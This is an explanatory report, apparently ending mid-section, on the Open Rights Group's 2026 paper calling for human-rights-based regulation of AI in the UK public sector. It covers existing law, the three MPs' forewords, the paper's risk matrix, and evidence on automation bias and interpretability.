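# The Open Rights Group's 2026 call to regulate AI in the UK public sector

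## What was published, who backed it and which rules already applied

On 3 September 2026 the Open Rights Group (ORG), a British group that campaigns for privacy and free speech online, published *AI and the Public Sector*, a policy paper by Richard Mackenzie-Gray Scott on the British state's use of artificial intelligence. In the press release, *ORG and MPs call for public sector use of AI to be regulated*, ORG asked the Minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan, to regulate public-sector AI in accordance with human rights. Public-sector AI means the systems that government departments, councils, police forces, the NHS and other public bodies use to do or support their work. Some perform a single task, such as scoring benefit claims for the risk of fraud. Others are generative systems, such as chatbots, which use one large model for many tasks. Often a company builds or sells the system (the provider)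 and a public body uses it (the deployer). The paper puts the number of public contracts for AI at more than 1,500, worth a reported £3.35 billion.

### A campaign group's paper

ORG, which published the paper, is a non-profit company founded in 2005 and based in London. Mackenzie-Gray Scott, who wrote the paper, is a lawyer and an Associate Fellow of the Bonavero Institute of Human Rights at the University of Oxford, though the university did not publish it. He has worked on cases before the UK Supreme Court and the Court of Appeal. His earlier book was about when states are responsible for what private actors do, a subject close to the question of who is responsible for a system that a company supplies and a ministry uses.

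Mackenzie-Gray Scott argues from existing research, opinion surveys and official documents, though the press release says the report "finds" its conclusions, which could suggest a fresh investigation. To support his claim that the public wants firmer rules, for example, he cites a YouGov survey in which 87% of respondents backed a law requiring developers to prove their systems safe before release. He also cites a survey by the Alan Turing Institute and the Ada Lovelace Institute, two British research bodies, in which 72% said that laws and regulations would make them more comfortable with AI. He begins with the labour, data and energy that go into AI systems, then covers problems in private companies and then in public bodies, and offers a method for judging which public tasks suit AI. He ends with eight proposals, ranging from an assessment of each system before use to an independent regulator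 with enforcement powers.

ORG's paper is easily mistaken for a parliamentary document because a parliamentary report on much the same subject came out eleven days later. The Joint Committee on Human Rights, a committee of MPs and peers, published *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) on 14 September, after an inquiry that received over 70 written submissions and held ten sessions of oral evidence. The committee looked at private companies as well as public bodies. The government has two months to respond to the committee's report, a procedural requirement that doesn't apply to ORG's paper.

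Three MPs from three parties wrote forewords to ORG's paper, and the committee's membership list includes none of them.

- Allison Gardner is a Labour MP, and so belongs to the governing party. She describes herself as a technologist and researcher, and wants checks on AI systems throughout their working life.
- Victoria Collins speaks for the Liberal Democrats on science, innovation and technology. Her main concern is that Britain is handing its digital future to systems it does not control.
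- Siân Berry is the Green MP for Brighton Pavilion. She goes furthest of the three, calling for a ban on live facial recognition.

Each foreword represents only the views of the MP who signed it, and the three MPs differ in how strongly they endorse the paper. Berry commends it to the government as a roadmap, while Gardner writes that its proposals should form part of an overdue debate.

### A new government and a promoted minister

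ORG timed its request for a change of prime minister. Andy Burnham succeeded Keir Starmer on 20 July 2026 without a general election, and Labour stayed in power. According to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026), Burnham used his first speech to promise to re-industrialise Britain through public procurement and put essential services under stronger public control. He was not referring specifically to AI contracts, but a group that objects to how the state buys AI could reasonably see a chance to press its case. In the press release, Mackenzie-Gray Scott called the change of government a new opportunity to align technology policy with human rights.

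Burnham also abolished the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which had led on AI under Starmer, and divided its work. Narayan, a junior minister there since September 2025, became Minister of State for AI on 20 July. The official list of *Ministerial Appointments* (2026) records that he "will attend Cabinet", though not as a full member. Stanciuc (2026), in *Kanishka Narayan becomes the UK's first cabinet-level AI minister*, reports that no AI minister had attended before. Howse and Figueiredo (2026), in *UK's AI strategy gains prominence with minister now at center of government*, read the appointment as a sign that AI policy had gained standing.

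The new post spans two departments. According to the official page for *The Rt Hon Kanishka Narayan MP*, his role in the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade covers AI policy, data infrastructure and the spread of AI through the economy. His role in the Cabinet Office, which coordinates the rest of government, covers AI strategy, the AI Security Institute and "public sector adoption". ORG was therefore asking for limits on public-sector AI from the minister whose job includes increasing its use. He may be the right person to ask, since he can change how adoption happens, but he also has a reason to resist anything that slows it down.

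### Reception

Only the trade press seems to have covered the paper. On the day of release, the regulatory news service MLex ran a short summary, *UK urged to create independent AI watchdog by privacy campaign group* (2026), which led with the proposed regulator, including its powers to block deployments and require audits. The telecoms publication Telecompaper, in *ORG warns of "unaccountable" public sector AI deployment in UK*, led with the charge that AI adoption serves big technology companies more than the public.

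No ministerial reply to the paper had come to light by early December 2026. Ministers don't have to answer a campaign group, so the lack of a reply is weak evidence of what they think of the paper. ORG continued its campaign with a petition, *Tell Andy Burnham to regulate AI* (2026), which had a target of 500 signatures. The committee's report does call for a government response, but in a *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026), which ORG published on 1 December, campaigners and experts told Burnham that the response had been due by 14 November and had not arrived.

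### The laws that already applied

The UK has no general statute on AI. Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding rules for the companies that develop the most powerful models, but the government has not yet brought them in. Several older laws still apply to public bodies, whether officials make decisions with or without software.

**The Human Rights Act 1998** gives effect in UK law to most of the rights in the European Convention on Human Rights. Under section 6, a public authority acts unlawfully if it acts incompatibly with those rights, unless an Act of Parliament leaves it no choice. The same rule can bind a private company while it carries out a public function. If a council runs software over local families' school, housing and benefit records to predict which children are at risk, it interferes with the families' right to respect for their private life. The council must then show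 that the interference has a legal basis and a legitimate aim, and goes no further than that aim requires. A family that believes the council went too far can bring a claim, and a court that agrees can order a remedy, sometimes including damages.

**The public sector equality duty**, in section 149 of the Equality Act 2010, applies in England, Scotland and Wales. It requires public bodies to have "due regard" to the need to end discrimination, advance equality of opportunity and foster good relations between groups. The duty governs how a body makes a decision but does not dictate the result. For example, a housing department that wants software to rank applicants must consider, both before buying it and while using it, whether the ranking pushes disabled people or ethnic minorities down the list. If the department considers this seriously and goes ahead, it may have met the duty even if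 others would have decided differently. A separate part of the Act bans discrimination itself.

The Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC), which enforces the Act, has applied the duty to AI in *Artificial intelligence in public services*, a guide with a checklist for public bodies. According to Local Government Lawyer's *Watchdog to monitor how public bodies use AI*, the EHRC did this because of emerging evidence that bias in algorithms can lead to worse treatment of people based on characteristics such as race and sex.

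**Data protection law** consists mainly of the UK GDPR, which Britain kept from EU law after Brexit, and the Data Protection Act 2018. Anyone who handles personal data must have a lawful basis, be open about it, and keep to what the purpose requires. A hospital must meet these conditions before passing patient records to a software company, whether or not the software involves AI.

The same law has special rules for automated decision-making, in which software makes decisions about people with little or no human involvement. *What does the UK GDPR say about automated decision-making and profiling?*, by the data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), sets out the old rule, which gave people a right not to be subject to a solely automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects. Section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced that rule, and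 regulations brought the replacement fully into force on 5 February 2026. In *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, the lawyer Emma Erskine-Fox describes the change as a move from a general prohibition with narrow exceptions to a more permissive system that relies on safeguards.

Whether the safeguards apply depends on two tests. The decision must be significant, and there must be "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The ICO's draft guidance of March 2026, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?*, gives the example of a system that profiles a claimant, decides whether the person qualifies for a benefit and sets the amount. If no official plays a meaningful part, the public body must do four things:

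- give the claimant information about the decision;
- let the claimant make representations about it;
- provide human intervention if the claimant asks for it;
- let the claimant contest the decision.

If an official plays a meaningful part in the decision, these four duties do not apply, although the rest of data protection law still does. Under the ICO's guidance, the official must understand the system, weigh the relevant facts and have the authority to change the result, all before the decision takes effect. Checking a sample of cases is not enough, because no official reviews the rest. The guidance is the regulator's interpretation, however, and the Act lets the Secretary of State define meaningful involvement by regulations, with Parliament's approval.

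The law stays stricter for sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnic origin. A body may base a significant, solely automated decision on such data only if the person explicitly consents, or if there is a substantial public interest and the decision is either necessary for a contract or required or authorised by law. Separate rules for police and other law enforcement bodies cover only decisions with adverse effects. They let a force withhold the four safeguards where, for example, applying them would prejudice a criminal investigation, but a person must then reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable. The test for the intelligence services is looser still, because a decision counts as entirely automated only if no person has an opportunity to accept, reject or influence it.

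**Judicial review** is how a court examines whether a public body acted lawfully. The judge considers whether the body had the power to do what it did, followed a fair procedure and reasoned rationally, not whether another decision would have been better. If a taxi driver lost a licence because a program flagged the driver as a risk, and the council could not explain the flag, the driver could argue that the procedure was unfair because nobody can answer a case without knowing what it is. In England and Wales the driver would have to bring the claim promptly, and within three months at most. If the driver won, the court would normally cancel the decision and send it back to the council, which could lawfully reach the same result by following a proper procedure. People often use judicial review to bring claims under the Human Rights Act and the equality duty too.

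### The register and the guidance

The Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) consists of a template for describing an algorithmic tool and a public register of the completed records. A department that puts a chatbot on its website to answer tax questions, for example, would use the template to state what the tool does, why the department chose it, what data it uses and who oversees it. The government requires its departments, and some agencies that serve the public directly, to publish records for tools within the standard's scope. This requirement is government policy and not law, so a missing record does not in itself breach a statute. Councils and police forces can take part voluntarily. Mackenzie-Gray Scott suggests the register as one possible place for reports of AI incidents.

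Official guidance also addresses this gap. In 2020 the Committee on Standards in Public Life, which advises the prime minister on ethical standards, judged the framework for public-sector AI a work in progress, partly because, as its *AI follow up report* recalls, it was unclear how the Equality Act applied to automated decisions in practice. The committee asked the government to settle which principles governed AI in the public sector and to write practical guidance. One later result is the government's 2025 AI Playbook, which sets out ten principles for civil servants, including human control at the right stages. For instance, an official who drafts a letter with a chatbot should read and correct it before sending it.

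The Playbook and the guides from the ICO and the EHRC create no new legal duties, though the regulators' guides explain existing ones. A public body may still lose a judicial review for departing from its own published policy without good reason.

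## The case made by the Open Rights Group and the three MPs

Mackenzie-Gray Scott accepts that equality, data protection and human rights law already apply to public-sector AI. His complaint is that hardly anyone checks whether the systems obey those laws, which leaves the people they harm to find out for themselves. He builds the case on three questions:

- Who decides whether, where and how public bodies use AI?
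- Do services improve when private companies design and run the systems, and at what cost?
- How can the state protect human rights while it adopts AI?

He suspects that suppliers with easy access to ministers have too much say in the decisions, and he doubts the promised savings. Both points are relevant to whether a system passes the legal test for interfering with someone's private life. A department will struggle to justify even a modest intrusion if it bought the system because the supplier pressed for it and never measured whether it helped.

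### How an unlawful system can escape notice

Much of the argument about rights comes from an earlier article that Mackenzie-Gray Scott wrote with Lilian Edwards, an emeritus professor at Newcastle University. In *The Inscrutable Code?*, Mackenzie-Gray Scott and Edwards (2025) looked at whether anyone outside government examines its software, from design to daily use. They found very little such scrutiny and called this the "deficient scrutiny problem".

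Their definition of automated decision-making is broader than the one in data protection law. It covers software that decides alone, recommends an outcome to an official, or only sets out the options. The difference matters because the law's four special safeguards no longer apply once an official plays a meaningful part, yet software that only advises can still influence thousands of decisions.

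Problems begin when software is designed and bought. Programmers have to turn legal rules into code, which means making many small policy decisions. For example, a rule may excuse benefit claimants who had a good reason for missing an appointment. The programmer must decide which recorded facts count as a good reason, and a reason with no box on the form is not counted. If nobody with legal knowledge takes part, an unlawful choice can enter the software unnoticed.

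Outsiders can rarely check the government's automated systems. Mackenzie-Gray Scott and Edwards drew on a register kept by the Public Law Project, a legal charity, which then listed 55 of them. For at least 29, the developer was undisclosed or unknown. One tool on the register picks out immigration cases for officers to pursue. Its filters include nationality, age and another protected characteristic, which the government blacked out when it answered a freedom of information request. A person selected by the tool could not find out which characteristic had counted. A system with an undisclosed developer may still be lawful.

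MPs and peers debate a bill before it becomes law, but a department need not show them the software that will apply the law to the public. Select committees can inquire once a system is running, though they have little power to stop it. The software applies the same hidden rule to everybody. Parliament has never approved caseworkers' manuals either, but a claimant's lawyer can usually read a manual, and a sensible official can depart from it in an odd case. One drawback of giving Parliament a bigger role is that a judge might be unable to ask whether MPs had examined a system properly, because the Bill of Rights of 1689 bars courts from questioning proceedings in Parliament.

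The courts can act only when somebody brings a claim. Even then, a judge depends on what the government discloses, and the common law presumes that a computer works properly unless someone shows otherwise. Mackenzie-Gray Scott and Edwards also fear that judges will defer to the government about its software, as they often did over pandemic measures. This is the weakest part of their argument, because some of the pandemic cases did not involve automated decisions, and judges may defer more in an emergency than over a routine benefits system.

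The two authors themselves cite counterexamples. In *Bridges* (2020) the Court of Appeal tested South Wales Police's use of facial recognition against data protection, equality and human rights law. In *Bates* (2019) the High Court exposed defects in Horizon, the accounting software whose figures the Post Office had used to prosecute hundreds of innocent sub-postmasters. Courts can evidently scrutinise such systems when they have good technical evidence, but in Horizon's case the scrutiny came late, after the software had been in use for about two decades.

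A successful claim may also leave the wider fault in place. If software makes 200,000 decisions a year and 1% are unlawful, 2,000 people are wronged. Most of them never learn that software played a part, some complain, and perhaps one goes to court. If that person wins, the judge will normally cancel only the decision in their case. The other 1,999 decisions stand unless the department looks for them, and a council that bought the same product may not realise that its copy has the same fault.

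A court can correct only what somebody brings before it, and people don't bring claims about systems they have never heard of. But Mackenzie-Gray Scott overstates this limit when he writes that judgments "cannot address systemic issues" with the technology. A ruling that a whole policy is unlawful stops the policy for everyone, and a higher court's reasoning binds lower courts in later cases. In the article, he and Edwards accept that judgments may inform regulators' guidance.

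Because of the same secrecy, nobody outside government can say whether unlawful systems are rare or common. The article makes a good case for looking for them, but it offers no basis for estimating how many a search would find.

### Reasons, responsibility and skill

The ORG paper also argues that AI can make public decisions harder to contest. To contest a decision, a person needs to know that a system was involved, what it did and whether the public body has since put it to a new use. Trade secrets can block disclosure of this information. People also usually want to know "why me?", and even an expert's account of the software may not answer that.

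The Joint Committee on Human Rights likewise heard that AI systems are opaque and that people often don't know when one affects them. ORG later gave a further example in *New report*, an October 2026 press release about AI in the immigration system, which describes officials routinely citing national security to refuse information requests or black out the answers. This is a campaign group's account of its own findings, but it is consistent with the earlier case of the immigration tool.

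Mackenzie-Gray Scott asks whether the law has fallen behind the technology or whether developers and public bodies have ignored the law. He leans towards the second answer, and concludes that the state may have to give up some systems to keep its decisions open to challenge. Sinclair (2025) argues in *Struggling to combat the code* that automation has amplified ambiguities already present in administrative law. If she is right, even a developer who wanted to follow the law would not always know what it required.

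The next difficulty is responsibility. When a public body buys a system, much of the decision-making moves to the provider, which chose the data and the design, but liability tends to fall on the deployer. For example, if a council uses bought-in software to rank families for visits by social workers, and the software wrongly ranks a family high, the council must answer for the mistake because it acted on the ranking. The family can still sue the council, since a public authority remains bound by the Human Rights Act whatever software it buys. But the council may be unable to explain the ranking, and the company that could investigate has no direct relationship with the family. The Joint Committee on Human Rights made a similar complaint, that large developers have far too much freedom to pass liability on to deployers, who are often less powerful and worse placed to spot a risk.

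Officials may lose the skill to catch errors. The usual remedy for unreliable software is a "human-in-the-loop", a person who checks the output before it takes effect. Mackenzie-Gray Scott thinks this arrangement is often backwards. If the software does the work and the official only approves it, automation bias leads the official to accept the output without properly checking it. He prefers an "AI-in-the-loop", where officials do the work and make the decision, and use software for a limited part of the work.

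With a human in the loop, for example, an AI system processes an application for disability benefit and proposes a refusal for an official to confirm. With AI in the loop, the official reads the application, forms a view, and then uses the system to check whether any of the medical evidence points the other way. The second approach keeps officials practising the job, while under the first they may gradually forget how to do it and new recruits may never learn. The argument applies even if the AI is good, because officials have even less reason to stay alert when the system is nearly always right.

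How fast such skills fade is a separate question. He cites a law review article, not a study of British officials, for the claim that reliance on AI wears down expertise until institutions suffer. The second arrangement also saves less time, which will matter to a department with a long backlog.

The last argument is about democratic legitimacy. People can accept a decision that goes against them if the official who made it can give reasons, listen to a reply and, through ministers, answer to voters. On this view, the exchange of reasons is part of what makes power public. Mackenzie-Gray Scott also appeals to the principle of non-domination, which holds that people are unfree when someone has unchecked power over them, even if that person never harms them. A hidden system that could cut off a person's benefits for reasons nobody can examine would violate this principle even if it made no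 mistakes.

Human officials often fall short of this ideal too. Mackenzie-Gray Scott and Edwards concede that some do little more than work through a checklist, and that computers may well decide such cases better. An elected government can also claim a mandate to modernise its services. The argument from legitimacy is therefore strongest where a decision calls for judgement and the public has had no say in handing it to a computer. It is fairly weak for tasks like automatically renewing a parking permit.

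### Who should carry the burden

These arguments share Mackenzie-Gray Scott's premise that the state and its suppliers, rather than the people affected, should have to find and fix harmful systems. He borrows the term "responsibilisation" for what happens now. A person who loses a payment must first suspect the software, then gather evidence about something she can't see, and then persuade officials to act. The department may save staff time while she spends hours on the telephone.

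Each of the earlier arguments supports the premise. Secrecy makes the faults hard for a claimant to find. Divided responsibility means she may not know whom to ask. If officials have lost the habit of questioning the system, her complaint reaches someone who can't assess it. The public body and its supplier have the records and the technical staff, and they can change the software. They can also examine thousands of decisions together and spot a pattern that no single claimant could see.

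For this reason, he does not think more individual rights would solve the problem. A letter telling someone that AI helped decide her case gives her one more thing to deal with, as do opt-outs, appeals and complaints procedures. Mackenzie-Gray Scott and Edwards write of reversing the burden of proof, so that government and industry would have to show that a system is lawful before using it, instead of waiting for an individual to show that it is not.

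Parliament's human rights committee has a slightly different emphasis. Its chair, Alex Sobel MP, described the fundamental aim in the UK Parliament news release *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026) as making sure that people know when AI plays a part in decisions about them and can seek redress. Both approaches have a place, as the ORG paper allows, and the premise works best as a rule about who must act first. Official checks will miss things. Determined claimants had to bring the *Bates* and *Bridges* cases, and an individual who knows the facts of her own life may notice an error that an auditor would overlook.

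Requiring public bodies to prove every system lawful in advance would also delay harmless tools, because they would have to wait for the same checks as dangerous ones. How acceptable that delay is depends on how well the state can tell the two apart.

### A ban on systems that engineers cannot explain

Mackenzie-Gray Scott also suggests a "red line", a type of AI that the law would ban throughout the public sector. He offers it to start a discussion and does not include it among his eight proposals. In his introduction, the ban would cover systems whose engineers cannot explain how or why they produce certain outputs, but later it covers systems whose engineers cannot explain how or why they generated an error.

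The two versions could have very different effects, depending largely on what "explain" means. A simple scoring model is explainable under any definition. Suppose a fraud model gives a benefit claimant 40 points for changing bank details and 20 for a late form, and flags anyone who scores over 50. If the change of bank details turns out to be a clerical mistake, an engineer can see at once that the score should have been 20 and the flag was wrong.

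Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, work differently. They produce text through calculations over billions of numbers that training has set, and no engineer chose those numbers one by one. Engineers can describe the training and the arithmetic, but that does not tell them why a model misread a particular letter. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes several ways of finding out:

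- Behavioural methods treat the model as a closed box and compare what goes in with what comes out.
- Attributional methods estimate which parts of the input influenced the output.
- Concept-based methods test whether the model's internal states encode a particular piece of information that people can recognise.
- Mechanistic methods try to trace the internal computations that caused the output.

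If engineers had to supply a complete mechanistic account of a large language model, no model in use today would pass. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of this research, mechanistic explanations are often incomplete and take much more time and resources as models grow. Most current methods for tracing a computation account for one token, which is a word or part of a word, and work poorly on behaviour that unfolds over a longer answer. Most of the successful explanations come from narrow tasks with fixed inputs, according to *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026), and a council's chatbot handles broader tasks and more varied inputs.

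A strict ban would therefore remove tools that transcribe meetings or draft routine letters, as well as those that help decide who gets a benefit. The narrower wording, about errors, would still ban them, because every such tool makes some errors and engineers can rarely trace an error to its internal cause.

Understanding a model better would not necessarily make it safer either. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) compared four mechanistic methods for correcting a language model's errors in a safety-critical task. The methods failed to correct the errors even though the model internally represented the relevant information almost perfectly. Rules that require interpretability tend to be based on the assumption that anyone who can see a fault can also repair it, and this result is evidence against it.

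Under a more workable rule, the provider would have to diagnose an error by reproducing it from stored records, showing which inputs changed the result and estimating how many other people the fault had affected, then prove by testing that the repair worked. Behavioural and attributional methods can support all of this without anyone having to examine the model's internal computations. For example, a hospital tool might leave a penicillin allergy out of a patient's summary. The engineers could run hundreds of similar records through it, discover that it misses allergies mentioned in scanned letters, change how it reads the scans and test it again. They still couldn't say which internal computation lost the allergy, but they would know when the fault occurs and whether they had fixed it. If they could find no pattern, or no repair that held up, the hospital would have to stop using the tool.

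Testing covers only the cases somebody thought to test, so for decisions about a person's legal entitlements, the official should also be able to give a reason that is valid without the model. For example, a language model might find the bank statement showing that a claimant has too much in savings, but the official can read the statement and the claimant can dispute it. If a score is the only ground for a decision, the department should either use a model in which engineers can directly see how the score is calculated, as in the fraud example, or use no model.

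This reading keeps the purpose of the red line, which is to stop public bodies acting on errors that nobody can account for, without demanding knowledge that nobody has. The remaining practical problem is that many suppliers build their products on another company's model, which their own engineers may be unable to inspect. The rule would have to say whose engineers must give the explanation, and the contract would have to make those engineers available. Mackenzie-Gray Scott addresses only part of this problem, arguing that public bodies should not have to explain errors that the provider can't.

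A system that passed the test could still be unacceptable, because even a clear rule can discriminate. He would also require evidence that the system brings a public benefit that justifies its risks.

### What the three MPs endorse

Each of the three MPs picks out different parts of the paper.

| | Allison Gardner (Labour) | Victoria Collins (Liberal Democrat) | Siân Berry (Green) |
|---|---|---|---|
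| Checks before use | Mandatory equality impact assessments | Requirements before adoption, not specified | Human rights assessments |
| Independent regulator | Yes | Not mentioned | Yes, accountable to Parliament |
| Suppliers | Warns of lock-in to US vendors | Transparent procurement, more competition, a "sovereign approach" | An end to lock-in, and open-source alternatives |
| Bans | Systems likely to pose a high risk to human rights | None named | Live facial recognition and biometric mass surveillance |
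| View of the paper | Part of an "overdue debate" | Every party should read it | A "roadmap worth following" |

Gardner's checks throughout a system's life, which she calls assurance, would start with the choice of data and cover whether AI is the right approach at all. As examples of what happens without them, she cites Horizon and the algorithm used for A-level results in 2020, when the pandemic had stopped exams. She also comes closest to endorsing the red line, writing that explainability "must be ensured" and that technical opacity is a political choice. Opacity is a choice in the case of the fraud model, since a department can choose a readable one, but not yet for large language models, because nobody can sell the department a fully readable version.

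Collins is the only one of the three who directly addresses the argument about burdens. She places responsibility for finding harmful systems on the government and the industry that works with it. Her other themes are commercial and strategic, and she presents the paper as a framework for action rather than "a counsel of caution". That description is generous, because Mackenzie-Gray Scott concludes that AI should be limited in the public sector and sees few signs so far that it will bring the public meaningful benefits. All three MPs are more hopeful than he is about what AI could do for public services.

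Berry follows his three questions closely, then goes well beyond his proposals. He does not call for a ban on live facial recognition, and comes closest in an endnote quoting a Council of Europe study that lists remote biometric recognition among the uses that might fall under a red line. Berry also wants protection for the livelihoods of workers and creators. Gardner adds her own concern that women and people from ethnic minorities are too often missing from the teams that work on AI.

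The three MPs agree that the government has moved too slowly, that the UK depends too much on foreign companies and that human rights need firmer protection when public bodies use AI. Gardner and Berry remind Labour of its manifesto promise to regulate the developers of the most powerful models, though such rules would have little effect on a council's benefit-scoring software. Berry recognises this and asks the government to extend the commitment to the public sector. None of the three discusses the paper's method for sorting tasks by risk, or its proposal that approval for high-risk systems should expire unless someone renews it.

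No MP from the Conservatives, Reform UK, the Scottish National Party, or the Welsh or Northern Irish parties wrote a foreword. ORG's cross-party support therefore comes only from the centre and left, though this does not show that the other parties oppose the paper. Gardner's endorsement is the most useful of the three because Labour has a majority in the Commons.

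## How the paper sorts public tasks by risk

Mackenzie-Gray Scott proposes sorting public tasks by risk before anyone buys software for them, using a grid of four quadrants that he calls the "Task Variability, Rights Vulnerability" (TVRV) matrix. A tool that sends library reminders shouldn't have to wait for the same checks as one that refuses benefits. He thinks the government has been asking where public bodies can use AI, and he wants the matrix to help them ask whether they should.

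### Two axes and four verdicts

The first axis is how much the task varies. Variability is low if the work is routine, comes up often and follows a standard procedure, and high if the demands change from case to case and no standard procedure fits them all.

The second axis, rights vulnerability, is high if an error could interfere with somebody's human rights. It is low if an error probably would not do so and officials could ordinarily reverse any interference that did occur.

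Mackenzie-Gray Scott puts no actual tasks on the grid, so the examples in this table are illustrations and not his.

| Quadrant | Variability | Rights vulnerability | His verdict on using AI | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 | High | High | Unjustifiable | Advising whether to take a child into care |
| Q2 | Low | High | Feasible, but perhaps unsuitable | Checking whether a claimant's savings are under the limit for a benefit |
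| Q3 | Low | Low | Suitable | Reminding people that their library books are due |
| Q4 | High | Low | Doubtful, but possible | Summarising residents' comments on the design of a park |

The verdicts depend on his argument that AI works when the task is clearly defined, the same patterns recur, and the right output follows consistently from the input. Library reminders meet all three conditions, and a wrong reminder rarely hurts anyone.

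Child protection meets none of them. Unusual cases are common there, so he expects AI to make more errors and the errors to be harder to spot. Officials would have to step in so often that the department might save no time. He therefore rejects AI in Q1 on grounds of efficiency as well as rights.

He expects just as many errors in Q4, but they do little harm there. The only reason he gives for using AI on such tasks is to let developers test or improve a system on difficult cases. He warns that even then, the public may have to put up with a bad service while the state experiments.

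Q2 is, in his view, perhaps the most complex quadrant. AI would do the work well, but a rare mistake could still cost someone the money they live on. The system's reliability would also make the people checking it less careful.

He adapted the grid from two works published in 2025. One is Melina Moleskis's article on behavioural science, *How to Know Which Decisions Deserve Your Energy, and Which Don't*. In the other, *Generative AI and Jobs*, Gmyrek and colleagues at the International Labour Organization, the UN's labour agency, index occupations by their exposure to generative AI. He does not explain how he derived his two axes from them. The index may also be a poor guide to the fraud-scoring models that many public bodies use, because those models are not generative.

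### A million benefit claims

The argument about Q2 depends on automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. Some invented numbers illustrate how much difference this bias could make.

Suppose a tool checks one million benefit claims a year and gets 0.5% of them wrong, which makes 5,000 errors. If the officials who review its output catch 80% of the errors, 1,000 wrong decisions reach claimants. If automation bias lowers the share they catch to 20%, 4,000 do, four times as many, even though the tool is no less accurate.

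Reviewers could miss errors because they are rare. An official who reviews 40 claims a day would come across one error a week on average. If the supplier cut the tool's error rate to 0.1%, the official would see one every five weeks and might reasonably stop expecting any.

The better tool could still be worth having. It would make 1,000 errors a year, and even if reviewers caught only 20% of them, 800 would reach claimants, compared with 1,000 from the worse tool with alert reviewers. In this example, fewer errors reach claimants only if the better tool's error rate is less than a quarter of the worse tool's. Mackenzie-Gray Scott describes how reviewers become less attentive when a tool is reliable, but he doesn't weigh that against the errors a more reliable tool avoids.

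An average can also hide who gets the errors. If all 5,000 fell on a group of 20,000 claimants with irregular earnings, a quarter of that group would get a wrong decision. The department could still truthfully report that its tool was 99.5% accurate.

There is good evidence that automation bias exists. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites a 1999 aviation study by Skitka and colleagues, in which people followed automated recommendations they would not have made themselves and cross-checked less when the automation was present. It also cites a 2020 study which found that dermatologists became less accurate when they saw a wrong answer from an AI system. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026) cites Green's 2022 argument that when policies require people to oversee government algorithms, those people in practice approve the outputs without properly checking them. Bainbridge's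 1983 explanation is that automation leaves people with the job of monitoring, which they do worst.

It is unclear from this evidence whether British benefit officials would catch 80% of errors or 20%. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence on general-purpose AI, the size and persistence of the bias appear to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable the user is. A department could measure the share its officials catch by adding claims with known errors to their review queue and counting how many they find.

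The best-studied remedy is to make people decide before they see the machine's recommendation. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* cites a 2021 finding by Buçinca and colleagues that this reduces over-reliance, though people prefer and trust designs without this step. The remedy resembles the AI-in-the-loop arrangement that Mackenzie-Gray Scott favours, and would be just as slow, because officials would have to work through all million claims themselves.

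### Problems with the grid

Mackenzie-Gray Scott's grid sets no threshold for what share of cases must follow the standard procedure before a task counts as routine, or for how likely an error must be to interfere with rights. An error only has to be capable of interfering, so even a library reminder sent to the wrong person in the house could count if the book was about leaving a violent partner.

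His wording is also inconsistent here. In the text, he says errors in a low-vulnerability task would "likely not" interfere with human rights. The picture of the grid omits "likely" because he left the word out of his instructions to Claude Sonnet 4.6, the Anthropic model he used to produce it. Hardly any task would qualify as low-vulnerability under the stricter wording. He later proposes extra safeguards for high-risk systems, but doesn't say whether "high risk" means a high place on this axis.

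Some tasks belong in more than one quadrant. Transcribing a social worker's visit to a family is routine, but a misheard word could end up in the file that a court reads before deciding where a child should live. Mackenzie-Gray Scott cites the Ada Lovelace Institute's research on tools that do this transcription, *Scribe and prejudice?* (2026), but does not place them on the grid. A department that wanted approval for a system could exploit this overlap between quadrants by dividing one serious task into several that look trivial, such as sorting the evidence, summarising it and suggesting a score. One way to prevent this would be to classify every step by the most serious decision that depends on it.

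The rights axis also measures only the harm caused by errors. A council that searches families' records for children at risk interferes with the families' privacy even when every prediction is correct. In a surveillance system, greater accuracy may make that interference worse.

The axis may be too strict in another respect, because the state can often justify interfering with a right. Mackenzie-Gray Scott calls AI in Q1 unjustifiable without applying the legal test for whether an interference is justified. A system that helped social workers find children in serious danger might pass that test, but the grid doesn't account for the good a system could do. Elsewhere in the paper he does ask for evidence of public benefit, so a public body that followed all his advice would still consider it.

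The most serious omission is a comparison with human officials. In the example, between 1,000 and 4,000 claimants in a million get a wrong decision when officials use the tool. If officials working without it would get 2% of claims wrong, that would be 20,000 wrong decisions, and the tool would be a great improvement even with inattentive reviewers. If they would get only 0.2% wrong, that would be 2,000, and the case for the tool would depend on whether its reviewers stayed alert. The task is in Q2 either way, so the department cannot tell from the grid which situation it is in.

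Counting errors is not enough to decide whether a public body should use a tool, because software can repeat the same mistake in every office that uses it, while a tired official makes scattered mistakes that colleagues may notice. But a public body that rejects a tool because it sometimes makes mistakes, without checking how often its own staff make them, may leave more people with wrong decisions.

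### Can AI do non-routine work?

The variability axis is based on the assumption that AI does badly at tasks that are not routine. Earlier in the paper, Mackenzie-Gray Scott lists an inability to reason or to understand information in context among AI's general limitations. By the end of 2026, the claim about reasoning was plainly wrong for the best systems.

Mathematics provides the clearest evidence. At the International Mathematical Olympiad, some of the world's best school-age mathematicians write proofs for six problems that they have never seen and that no standard procedure can solve. In July 2025, more than a year before ORG published the paper, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems, enough for a gold medal.

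He may mean something narrower by "reasoning", since he contrasts AI with people who build trust by giving reasons to one another. The Olympiad results don't refute that point, but they are evidence against the broader claim that AI performs badly on unfamiliar work, which the variability axis depends on.

Another test is whether the work takes a long time. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task at which the model succeeds half the time. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR estimates how long a human expert needs for each task, then fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from that time.

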